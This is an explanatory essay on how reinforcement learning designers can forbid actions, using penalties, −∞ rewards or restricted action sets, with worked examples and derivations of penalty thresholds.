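# Modelling forbidden actions as reward shaping in reinforcement learning

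## What it means to forbid an action to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, often thousands or millions of runs in a simulator, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. The designer sets the rewards rather than specifying what to do in each situation, and the agent learns its behaviour from them.

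That division of labour suits goals that come in degrees, such as a shorter route or a higher score, better than it suits prohibitions. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out that many outcomes outside the simulator are so harmful that an agent has to avoid them altogether. They note that there are emails a personal assistant should never write, and that a cooking robot might use a poisonous ingredient. Sometimes the designer can trace such an outcome to one action in one kind of situation. A *forbidden action* here is one that the designer wants the agent never to take in a given state.

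The designer can either make the action unattractive by changing the reward that follows it, or remove it from the set of actions the agent chooses from. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Mannheim, describes the second measure as a special case of the first, although the two look different in kind. Judging that claim requires a few definitions, which can be introduced with the example of a small robot.

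### A robot that should not search on a low battery

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, uses the example of a robot that collects cans. The robot chooses its actions based on its energy level, which is high or low. Searching for cans drains the battery, and if it runs out during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot. The reward is the number of cans collected.

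To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the robot has only two actions, searching and recharging. Searching always collects 3 cans. If the battery is high, a search leaves it low. If the battery is already low, a search leaves the robot stranded, and a member of staff carries it back to the charger, so it starts the next step with a high battery. Recharging collects no cans and also leads to a high battery.

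The energy level is the *state*, searching and recharging are the *actions*, and the cans are the *reward*. These and the rule that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards, and this figure is the *return*:

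r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Only the next reward counts at γ = 0, while all rewards count equally at γ = 1, where their sum may grow without limit if the process never ends. The robot example uses γ = 0.5.

The *value* V of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. The value Q of an action in a state is the return to expect if the agent takes that action once and follows the policy afterwards. Under the best policy, the *optimal* one, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

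Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over the possible next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. In every state, an optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q, and V is that highest Q.

A robot that always searches earns 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which adds up to 6. No policy earns more, and the other values follow from the equation.

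| Battery | Action | Cans | Next state | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 3 | Low | 6 |
| High | Recharge | 0 | High | 3 |
| Low | Search | 3 | High, after a rescue | 6 |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | High | 3 |

The optimal robot therefore searches on a low battery and strands itself every second step. It has learned correctly, because its reward is the number of cans it collects, it loses no cans when it is rescued, and the reward does not account for the member of staff who rescues it. If the robot could not search on a low battery, it would alternate between searching and recharging, and the values would drop to 4 on a high battery and 2 on a low one. A designer who wants this ban has to accept the loss of cans and find a way to implement the ban.

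### Reward shaping, broad and narrow

*Reward shaping*, in the broad sense, is any change to an agent's reward meant to change its behaviour. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) use the term in roughly this way in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, where an engineer alters the rewards from a fixed reward function to influence the agent's learning. The agent receives r + F instead of the original reward r, where F is a *shaping function* that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The simplest case is a *penalty*, where F is a fixed negative number when the agent takes the forbidden action and zero otherwise.

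Shaping functions are easy to get wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. The slides also give a toy example in which each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can maximise its total reward by doing this forever instead of reaching the goal.

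Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the class of shaping functions that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and let the shaping function be the discounted difference of potentials between the next state and the present one:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, a rider who gains a reward of 3 for a step forward loses it again while circling back. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

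The proof, as Klassen sets it out, takes only a few lines. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right. The terms regroup as follows:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The first three terms inside the brackets are the shaped reward, r + F, so the whole line is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q − Φ as its solution. Shaping shifts the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action that was best before is still best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, so good but imperfect policies also keep their ranking.

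This is useful to a designer who wants to speed up learning but not to one who wants to forbid an action, because potential-based shaping cannot lower the rank of an optimal action. In the robot example, the two purposes conflict. An ideal potential is the optimal value, which is 6 in both states. With this potential, every search gives a shaped reward of 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 and every recharge gives 0 + 3 − 6 = −3. The robot can now tell from the next reward which action is better, so it quickly learns to search on a low battery, even though doing so strands it.

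Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further knowledge of the MDP, no other form of shaping function guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. If the forbidden action was optimal, a penalty that works as a ban must change the optimal policy, so it cannot take this form. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping functions, which lack the guarantee. Such functions let a designer forbid an action, but they carry the same risk as in the bicycle example, because changing the reward to remove one behaviour may introduce another that nobody wanted.

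### Several agents, and someone who governs them

When two can-collecting robots share a floor, how many cans each one collects depends on where the other has been. The standard model for this is the *stochastic game*, which has a set of agents, a set of states, and an action set and a reward function for each agent. At every step, all agents choose their actions at once. The probabilities of the next state and each agent's reward depend on this joint action. An MDP is a stochastic game with one agent. Oesterle builds on a refinement of the model in which each agent sees only an *observation*, a partial or noisy view of the state.

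With several agents there is often no single best policy, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. Game theorists look instead for an *equilibrium*, a joint choice from which no agent gains by deviating alone. An equilibrium can be poor for everybody. In Braess' paradox, closing a road in a congested network can improve the traffic, even though every driver who used it was choosing sensibly. There can therefore be reason to forbid an action that harms nobody until enough agents take it, such as driving down a particular road, as well as one that is objectionable in itself, such as the single robot's search on a low battery.

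Somebody has to notice this and act on it. Oesterle calls this entity the *governance*. It is outside the agents and intervenes in the system to reach a system-level objective, such as the total welfare of the agents. It can intervene at four places in the loop between agents and environment, and all four exist for the can-collecting robots.

- **Observations.** The governance changes what agents see. A doctored gauge could hide from the robot how low its battery is, or warn it earlier.
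- **Rewards.** It changes what agents receive, for instance by deducting cans for every search on a low battery.
- **Action sets.** It changes what agents can do, and takes searching off the list when the battery is low.
- **Transitions.** It changes what follows from an action. A robot that sets off on a low battery finds itself steered to the charger.

Oesterle considers interventions on observations and transitions somewhat artificial and of little practical use, and concentrates on the other two. That seems right for a road authority, which can close a street or charge for its use but can hardly change where it leads. It is less clear for a designer who trains the agent. Abel and colleagues place a human, or a program standing in for one, between a single agent and its environment, and they list state manipulation alongside action pruning and reward shaping. Training an agent in a simulator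 before deploying it can count as state manipulation.

The four points can also be combined. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid world with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human keeps the action from reaching the environment, tells the agent that it is still on the same square, and sends it a reward of −200 or less. The agent never enters the lava, but it still chooses the forbidden action and learns from a penalty. It gets no sign that a human intervened, so as far as it can tell, this is how the environment normally works.

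### What "forbidden" can mean

The lava world shows that forbidding an action can mean different things in everyday language. The action may be *impossible*, so the agent cannot take it whatever it would gain. It may violate a *norm*, which the agent can break but faces a penalty for breaking. Or the designer may care about the action only because of an *outcome* that should not occur. On a street, for example, the first is a car that cannot exceed a certain speed, the second is a speed limit enforced with a fine, and the third is the wish that no child be run over.

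Researchers on multi-agent systems have argued for decades about the difference between impossible actions and norms, variously calling them "hard constraints" and "norms" or "hard norms" and "soft norms". Oesterle, who surveyed this work, reports that many of them treat norms as part of social reality, which is why agents can violate them. Such a norm needs sanctions, so it is closely related to reward shaping. Rotolo and van der Torre, whom Oesterle cites, also make a practical case for norms. They argue that building compliance into a system can be very hard because rules have to be consistent and enforcement is complex, and they consider norms better suited to open and distributed systems.

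Oesterle's own model instead defines a *restriction* as the subset of actions that an agent is allowed to take, and requires every agent to give all other actions probability zero. He deliberately does not distinguish what an agent may do from what it can do. This holds by stipulation in the model, but on a real street somebody still has to build the barrier, and if drivers can go round it, the restriction is only a norm.

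A finite penalty, by contrast, always creates a norm, which the agent can break. The robot penalised for searching on a low battery can still do so, and it will whenever the cans are worth more than the penalty. The designer may call the action forbidden, but the penalty only lowers the robot's reward for taking it.

Outcomes are harder to forbid than actions. Banning the low-battery search prevents strandings only because nothing else causes them in this simple world. With a worn-out battery, the robot might strand itself on an ordinary search, and the designer would have to ban more actions or accept some risk. Leike and colleagues argue, however, that rewards can in principle secure outcomes too. Let H be the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as intended, and suppose the agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history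 so far belongs to H. Then, provided H is not empty, any optimal policy stays in H with probability 1. When chance plays a part, the argument also requires a policy that can stay in H for certain; otherwise the agent can at best make a violation unlikely.

Even where such a policy exists, the argument is about optimal agents. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that training can produce the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct, because the rewards may be too sparse or of the wrong order of magnitude, the agent may explore too little, or training may stall. Exploration is also a problem because an agent that learns by trial and error finds out about a penalty by incurring it. The designer of a cooking robot, for example, wants it to know not to serve poison before it has ever done so.

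### The claim that a ban is a reward

Against this background Oesterle's remark is bolder than it looks. In his discussion chapter he writes that restrictions "can be seen as a special form of reward shaping", one in which the governance assigns 0 to allowed actions and −∞ to forbidden ones. The 0 is best read as what the governance adds to the agent's ordinary reward. If R(s) stands for the restriction in state s, the shaping function is

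F(s, a) = 0 if a belongs to R(s), and −∞ if it does not.

In the preceding chapter he is more careful and calls a restriction "similar" to such a reward. On the strong reading, an impossible action is a norm with an infinite penalty, and the distinction between the two, much discussed in the multi-agent literature, disappears in the limit. A designer could then pick whichever was easier to program. On the weak reading, the two may agree in some respects and differ in others, and the choice between them has consequences.

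The strong reading holds for the can-collecting robot. If searching with a low battery has a reward of −∞, its Q-value is also −∞, whatever happens afterwards. The robot recharges instead, and its values are 4 and 2, the same as when the action was removed. But this case is easy because the robot has an allowed action in both states and its values can be calculated by hand. A learning agent has to estimate values from the rewards it has received, and Klassen and Oesterle both define the reward function as returning real numbers, which excludes −∞.

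## Zero reward and minus infinity as ways to forbid an action

Oesterle's shaping function adds 0 to an allowed action's ordinary reward, so the allowed actions keep their order. Setting the forbidden action's reward to zero often does not forbid the action, though a designer might try this to avoid infinite numbers.

Suppose searching on a low battery gives the can-collecting robot zero reward but still ends in a rescue that leaves it with a high battery. Recharging also gives zero reward and leads to a high battery, so both actions have the value 0 + 0.5 · 4 = 2. The robot no longer gains by stranding itself, but it has no reason to avoid it either. If it breaks ties at random, it will still need a rescue half the times its battery runs low.

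### Zero for a rejected action

Many machines block forbidden actions before they take effect. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) mentions cleaning robots that turn round at an obstacle and monitors that keep a robot's motors from overheating. The paper studies systems that reject a hazardous action, leave the state unchanged and give zero reward, so the action appears to the agent to have done nothing.

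The Bellman equation gives the value of such an action. The reward is 0 and the next state is s again, so

Q(s, rejected action) = 0 + γ · max Q(s, a′) = γV(s).

Choosing the forbidden action wastes a step. If γ is below 1, this is a loss whenever V(s) is positive. When the robot's battery is low, V(s) is 2, so a rejected search is worth 1, while recharging is worth 2. The robot therefore recharges, and the ban works without any penalty.

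The best allowed action is worth (1 − γ)V(s) more than the rejected one. The gap is wide in this example because γ is 0.5, but Seurin and colleagues point out that γ usually lies between 0.99 and 0.999, which makes the rejected action worth only 1% or 0.1% less. That is enough for a perfect optimiser, but a learning agent has to detect the difference in noisy estimates. They tested DQN, a standard method in which a neural network estimates Q, in a maze with five types of room and 15 actions, of which only 3 worked in any given room. DQN reached the exit 20% of the time and kept repeating forbidden actions. In a text adventure with 46 commands, most of which the game rejected, it succeeded about half the time, and in the failed runs it never found the reward. An agent that has never found the reward has no reason to estimate V(s) as anything but 0, and if V(s) is 0, a rejected action is worth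 as much as any other.

To fix this, they left the reward unchanged and added a term to the training objective that pushes the estimated value of a forbidden action at least 0.1 below that of every valid one. They also trained a second network to predict which actions were valid. The agent then attempted fewer forbidden actions and solved both tasks more often. They justify the extra term by saying that an optimal policy never takes a rejected action, because the action keeps the agent where it is. This is true in their experiments, where rewards lay between 0 and 1, but not in general.

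### An agent that prefers to stand still

Consider an agent that is five steps from its goal and receives −1 for every step until it gets there, a common way to make an agent hurry. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal is worth

−(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) ≈ −4.10.

The agent starts next to a door that it must not open. If it tries, the system rejects the action and gives a reward of zero. Trying the door once and then walking to the goal is worth 0.9 · (−4.10) ≈ −3.69, which is better than the −4.10 for setting off at once. Trying it ten times first is worth about −1.43, and trying it forever is worth 0. The optimal agent therefore keeps trying the door and never reaches the goal, even though it has nothing to gain from opening the door, because zero is the highest reward available.

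The designer can repair this by deducting an amount c for each rejected attempt. Let V(s) now be the value of the state when the agent uses only permitted actions. Trying the forbidden action k times and then doing the best permitted thing is worth

−c(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) + γᵏV(s) = (1 − γᵏ) · (−c / (1 − γ)) + γᵏ · V(s).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of V(s) and −c/(1 − γ), which is what the agent gets if it keeps trying forever. The average is below V(s) exactly when −c/(1 − γ) is below V(s), or

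c > −(1 − γ)V(s).

The condition is the same for any number of attempts, including infinitely many. If it holds in every state, the permitted values also solve the Bellman equation with the forbidden actions included, so the agent gains nothing by spreading its attempts over several states. Where V(s) is positive, the right-hand side is negative and c = 0 is enough. For the agent at the door, c has to be about 0.41, since with a penalty of 0.4 it would continue to stand still.

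At a distance of n steps from the goal, the threshold is 1 − γⁿ, which never reaches 1. The designer can therefore give a rejected attempt the same −1 reward as any other step, and the agent will walk to the goal from any distance. More generally, if no permitted step has a penalty above K, then V(s) is at least −K/(1 − γ), and any c above K works in every state, so the designer does not need to know V(s). The rule is this simple because a rejected action only delays the agent. If the action takes effect, a finite penalty must also outweigh whatever the agent gains from it.

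### Minus infinity and the perfect optimiser

A penalty of −∞ seems to make such calculations unnecessary. To see when it does, we can consider an MDP with finitely many states and actions, finite ordinary rewards, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and at least one allowed action in every state. The agent can see the state, knows all rewards and transition probabilities, and computes the best policy exactly.

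If a policy has some chance of ever taking a forbidden action, its expected return includes a positive probability times a positive discount times −∞, which is −∞. Its other rewards cannot offset this, because their discounted sum is finite. If a policy never takes a forbidden action, the governance adds 0 at every step, so the return is finite and the same as it would be without governance. At least one such policy exists, because every state has an allowed action, so the best policy must be among them. These are also exactly the policies an agent could choose from if the forbidden actions did not exist, and their returns would be the same. Forbidding actions with −∞ therefore gives the same optimal policies and values as removing those actions.

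A forbidden action has a Q-value of −∞, so it doesn't affect the maximum in the Bellman equation as long as at least one alternative has a finite Q-value. The equation is then the same as that of the restricted problem, in which the forbidden action is unavailable.

If the agent always starts in the same state, a policy can prescribe a forbidden action in a state it never reaches without lowering its return. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) discuss a two-state example of this kind in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a paper on which goals a reward can express. They treat two policies that differ only in an unreachable state as equally good, because both lead to the same histories. But a restriction applies in that state too, which matters if somebody later puts the agent there. Requiring the policy to be optimal from every starting state rules out such policies.

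Under these conditions, then, the strong reading of Oesterle's remark is correct, and a ban is a reward of −∞.

### What minus infinity does to learning

A learning agent does not solve the Bellman equation in one go. In Q-learning, a common method, it corrects its estimate a little after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The first time the agent takes a forbidden action, r is −∞ and so is the new estimate. The second time, the bracket contains −∞ minus −∞, which is undefined. A computer returns "not a number", which spreads to every calculation that uses it.

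A programmer can avoid the subtraction by writing the update as (1 − α) times the old estimate plus α times the new target. The estimate then stays at −∞ regardless of later rewards. If a faulty sensor flags an allowed action as forbidden even once, the agent will never again choose that action based on its estimated value.

With a neural network the damage is wider, because the same weights produce the estimates for all states. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that reduces the error. An infinite error makes the gradient infinite or undefined, and one such update ruins the estimates even for states in which the designer has forbidden nothing. Methods that adjust the policy directly are no safer, because they typically multiply each adjustment by the agent's return minus an average return. Both can be −∞, which makes the difference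 undefined.

Large finite penalties cause a milder form of the same trouble. In *SARC*, a working paper on enforcing rules on AI agents in regulated industries, Besanson (2026) states that the numerical conditioning of the reward signal worsens without limit as the penalty grows, so small errors have ever larger effects. Besanson does not measure this. Programmers use −∞ without trouble in the scores from which a policy computes its probabilities, but this removes the action and leaves the reward unchanged.

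Exploration causes a separate problem, because many agents occasionally pick a random action to discover better ones. If these can include forbidden actions, every policy the agent follows has some chance of a violation and therefore an expected return of −∞. A method that evaluates the policy the agent is following then cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. Q-learning avoids this problem because the maximum in its update assumes that the agent will choose the best action from the next step on, whatever it does while exploring.

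### States in which the agent may do nothing

The equivalence also depends on every state having an allowed action, and several reasonable bans together can break this condition. Suppose the robot's charger overheats when it has to fill an empty battery, so the designer also forbids recharging a low battery but still allows topping up a high one. Both actions on a low battery are now worth −∞. On a high battery, searching is worth 3 + 0.5 · (−∞) = −∞, because it leads to a low one. The robot therefore tops up its battery forever and collects nothing. This still follows the designer's rules, since the robot avoids a low battery, where either action would break one.

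If the robot starts with a low battery, it cannot avoid a violation, so every policy has a return of −∞. One policy recharges once against the rules and then stays at the charger, while another strands the robot at every second step. A designer would prefer the first policy, but both have the same return because adding −∞ to −∞ gives −∞ again, whereas a finite penalty would distinguish between them.

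Removing the forbidden actions doesn't solve this problem either. If a restriction in Oesterle's model leaves the agent no allowed actions, the agent has no policy, whereas with −∞ it has many equally bad ones. In a traffic simulation where the governance closes roads, Oesterle makes sure that drivers always have at least one open path. A designer who uses −∞ also needs to check that the agent always has at least one allowed action.

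### When a forbidden outcome can happen by chance

With a worn battery, the robot can strand itself even on an ordinary search. Suppose this happens on one search in a thousand, and the designer attaches −∞ to being stranded, however it comes about. A search on a high battery is then worth

0.999 · x + 0.001 · (−∞) = −∞,

whatever the value x of a successful search. The robot stays at the charger even if it could collect cans for years. If the charger also has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the robot stranded, everything is worth −∞, and the reward no longer distinguishes a chance of one in a million from a certainty.

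With a finite penalty the agent can compare risks, but it will also accept some. Besanson works through a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that gains G with probability 1 − ε and leads to a violation, with a penalty of M, with probability ε. The risky action is better if (1 − ε)G − εM is positive, which is the case if

ε < G / (G + M).

For a gain of 3 cans, the robot accepts any risk below 1% if the penalty is 297, and any risk below 0.1% if it is 2,997. However large M is, the agent will take a small enough risk. Besanson concludes that a hard constraint does not belong in the reward, and proposes recording violations as a separate cost with a limit of zero. This removes the infinite numbers, but a limit of zero still excludes every policy with any chance of a violation. With a worn battery and an unreliable charger, no policy would qualify. The difficulty comes from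 the designer's refusal to accept any risk, so changing the notation does not remove it.

Decision theorists have an exact description of what is unusual about this refusal. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a preference between *lotteries*, in which each possible history has some probability, and list the axioms a preference must satisfy for a reward to express it. Four of these come from von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem is the basis of expected utility theory. One of the four is *continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, there must be a probability p such that

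pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

The left-hand side is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and ~ means "equally good". Let A be a search that brings back 3 cans, B an idle step at the charger and C a stranding. With a penalty of 297 for stranding, the lottery and the idle step are equally good at p = 297/300 = 0.99. This break-even point moves closer to 1 as the penalty grows. No break-even point exists for a designer who accepts no risk of stranding, because the lottery is worse than the idle step at any p below 1 and better at p = 1, where the cans are certain.

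Such a preference violates continuity, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, no assignment of real numbers to histories has an expected value that reproduces it. Bowling and colleagues prove that rewards that depend only on the latest step can express a preference if and only if it satisfies the four axioms and a fifth, which governs how adding a step at the beginning of a history affects the preference. A finite penalty therefore cannot express "never, at any probability" unless the designer can rule out very small risks in advance.

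A penalty of −∞ does not express this preference either, because it violates a second axiom, *independence*. If one option is better than another, it must remain better when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. Three cans are better than none. If both options carry the same added 0.1% chance of a stranding, even the strictest designer would still prefer the three cans, but a penalty of −∞ makes the two options equally bad. This designer wants to make a stranding as unlikely as possible first, and to consider the number of cans only when the risks are equal. This strict priority ordering satisfies independence and violates only continuity, but expressing it takes two numbers instead of one.

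It is debatable whether a designer should want a strict ordering. Most people behave as continuity requires, for instance when they accept a tiny chance of a fatal accident to drive to the cinema. A strict ordering would make the robot give up any number of cans to reduce the risk of a stranding from 1.1 in a million to 1.0 in a million. When everything carries some risk, the cans would almost never affect the robot's choices.

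### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral philosophers face a parallel problem. Absolutist ethical theories hold that certain kinds of act are wrong whatever the consequences. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how such a theory should deal with an act that may or may not be of a prohibited kind. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) summarises their main example. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Nobody knows for sure whether the skier is doing it on purpose, so it is unclear whether a prohibition on intentionally killing an innocent person applies.

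Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers to the question of how probable a violation must be before an absolute prohibition applies. The first is any probability above zero, which makes almost everything wrong. His example is Anscombe's view that one must never knowingly punish an innocent person. Since guilt is never completely certain, no court could convict anybody. The second is a probability of 1, but then the prohibition hardly ever applies and there is little point in having it. The third is a threshold between the two, so that a court might convict when the probability of innocence is below, say, 1%. A reward of −∞ for an outcome corresponds to the first answer.

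One way to defend that answer is to prohibit only what a person can be certain of. The doctrine of double effect always forbids harming the innocent intentionally, but sometimes permits harming them as a foreseen side effect. A military pilot who does not know whether a bomb will kill civilians still knows whether he intends it to. Huemer reports that Smith and Jackson doubt that people can be absolutely certain of their own intentions. He adds what he considers a more serious objection, that the prohibition may also depend on an uncertain fact, such as whether the person harmed is innocent.

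The counterpart in reinforcement learning is to forbid the action instead of the outcome. The doubt about intentions has little force here, because a program can record exactly which action it selects. Uncertain facts remain a problem. Searching is forbidden only when the battery is low, and the robot has to rely on its gauge. If the gauge shows a high battery but has a 2% chance of being wrong, a reward of −∞ for low-battery searches makes the expected reward of searching −∞. A governance that can measure the battery reliably avoids this problem by restricting the actions. In Oesterle's model, agents receive the current restriction along with their observation, so the robot can search whenever the restriction allows it. When the agent only partially observes the state, −∞ and a restriction can therefore lead to different behaviour, even if the agent optimises perfectly.

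A risk threshold avoids paralysis, but Huemer thinks it violates a plausible principle, that two rights don't make a wrong. He describes two acts with very good consequences, each with a risk just below the threshold. Each is permissible whether or not the other takes place, but doing both is prohibited because their combined risk is above the threshold.

The can-collecting robot would face this problem every day. Suppose the threshold is 1% and each search has a 0.9% chance of stranding the robot. One search is acceptable, but the risk over two searches is 1 − 0.991² ≈ 1.8%, and over a hundred it is about 60%. If the designer applies the threshold to each search, the robot will probably strand itself eventually. If the designer applies it to the whole run, the robot may search once and never again, although the second search is no more dangerous than the first. The prohibition doesn't specify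 which way to apply the threshold.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, identifies a related weakness in theories that ignore possibilities below some probability, because what they ignore depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A 1.5% chance that the robot strands itself is above the threshold, but if one divides it into a 0.8% chance of stranding in the corridor and a 0.7% chance of stranding in the yard, both parts fall below the threshold.

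Lazar (2019) argues that absolutism can answer its critics using orthodox expected utility theory, which is surprising given their conflict over continuity. The robot shows one way to reconcile the two. Its return from collecting cans cannot exceed 6. If stranding gives a reward of −594, a gamble with a risk p of stranding is worth at most 6(1 − p) − 594p, which is negative for any p above 1%. No number of cans can then justify a larger risk, so the agent behaves as if it had an absolute threshold, although all the numbers are finite and its preferences satisfy continuity. Huemer's puzzle does not arise either, because if an agent that maximises expected utility prefers doing each of two acts to omitting it, whether or not it does the other, it also prefers doing both to doing only one or neither.

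This works only because the possible gain has an upper limit. If the robot could collect cans without limit and without discounting, a large enough haul would justify any risk short of certainty, however large the finite penalty. To make a finite penalty work as a prohibition, a designer therefore has to know how much the agent could gain by violating it.

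## How large a finite penalty must be

Suppose the designer subtracts P from the reward whenever the agent takes a forbidden action. Let V_R(s) be the highest value that the agent can achieve from state s using only allowed actions. For the can-collecting robot, V_R is 4 on a high battery and 2 on a low one. If an agent takes the forbidden action a in state s once and then goes back to allowed actions, its gain over an agent that always complies is, before the penalty,

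g(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V_R(s′)] − V_R(s).

The penalty works as a ban if P > g(s, a) for every state and every action forbidden in it.

Comparing single violations is enough, even for an agent that plans a series of them. By definition, V_R solves the Bellman equation of the restricted problem. If the condition holds, a forbidden action is worth r(s, a) − P + γE[V_R(s′)], which is less than V_R(s), so adding the forbidden actions doesn't change the maximum in any state. V_R therefore also solves the Bellman equation of the penalised problem, and for γ below 1 that equation has only one solution. Conversely, if P is below g(s, a) somewhere, an agent in that state does better by violating once. The largest g over all states and forbidden actions is the agent's *deterrence threshold*. This is the smallest penalty at which the agent stops preferring the forbidden action, and at exactly this penalty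 it is indifferent.

The robot's only forbidden action, searching on a low battery, has a threshold of 3 + 0.5 · 4 − 2 = 3 cans. Giving that search zero reward is the same as applying a penalty of exactly 3, which is why the robot was indifferent between searching and recharging. A penalty of 3.01 produces the same behaviour as −∞. The rule for rejected actions is another special case, in which r = 0 and s′ = s, so the gain is −(1 − γ)V_R(s).

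The difficulty with the exact condition is that V_R is the solution of the restricted problem, which the designer rarely knows before training. A cruder bound needs only the range of the rewards. The violation itself earns at most r_max, everything after it is worth at most r_max/(1 − γ), and complying is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). Hence

g(s, a) ≤ r_max + γ · r_max/(1 − γ) − r_min/(1 − γ) = (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

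and any penalty above the right-hand side is sufficient. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 100. At γ = 0.999 it is 1,000.

For the robot, the bound is 6, twice the penalty needed, but in other environments it is exactly the penalty needed. One example is an environment with a forbidden door, where the agent has no cans to collect on its own side but collects one at every step on the other, including the step through the door. Going through once is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and staying outside is worth 0. A penalty of 99 is 99 times the largest single-step reward, but the agent would still go through, because it would be penalised only once and would keep collecting cans forever.

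### Violations that nobody notices

So far, every violation has incurred the penalty. If the designer detects a violation only with probability q, the expected penalty is qP, and the condition becomes P > g(s, a)/q. With q = 0.01, the general bound rises from 100 to 10,000.

False alarms raise the required penalty further. Suppose the detector also flags allowed actions, with probability f at every step. The expected penalty per step is then fP for complying and qP for violating. Only the difference deters violations, so P must exceed g(s, a)/(q − f). If f is 0.5%, the required penalty rises from 10,000 to 20,000. If the detector flags allowed and forbidden actions equally often, no penalty is large enough.

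This is enough for an agent that knows the detection probability q, but other agents have to learn the expected penalty from experience. If q is 1%, an agent has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of receiving no penalty in its first hundred violations, and until it receives one, it has no evidence that violations are penalised. A penalty of 10,000 applied to 1% of violations has a mean of 100 per violation and a standard deviation of about 995, so the agent needs roughly 9,900 violations to estimate the mean to within about 10. That defeats the purpose if the designer wanted to prevent violations in the real world. Better detection lets the agent learn the expected penalty from fewer violations than a larger penalty does, even when q · P is the same.

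### Violations that come later

Often the designer can recognise a bad state but not the action that made it unavoidable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is already going too fast and is too close to stop. They call a state *irrecoverable* if it leads to an unsafe state whatever the agent does next. The designer lists only the unsafe states, and the agent must learn to avoid the irrecoverable ones too.

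They assume that the environment is deterministic and that an irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within H steps. In their model, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every step from then on. Their Lemma 3.1 states that every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The proof compares the best possible unsafe path with the worst possible safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max per step for H steps and then loses C at every later step, so its return is at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ). After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the unsafe bound to be smaller than the safe bound and solving for C gives the lemma.

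Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result for an agent that pays only once, on reaching a failure state, after which the process ends. They also assume deterministic dynamics and a limit on the time to failure, and they derive an explicit threshold p*. A charge of C per step forever is equivalent to a single charge of C/(1 − γ), so the two can be compared. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the values are:

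| Steps to violation, H | Charge per step, C | Equivalent single charge, C/(1 − γ) | Single-charge threshold, p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 13 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 | 177 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 | 15,300 |

The two derivations nearly agree. At H = 10, a single penalty of 11 is enough, although the general bound for a forbidden action is 100. The smaller penalty suffices because the agent stops receiving reward once it reaches the unsafe state, and so gains at most ten steps of reward, whereas the agent that went through the door kept its gain.

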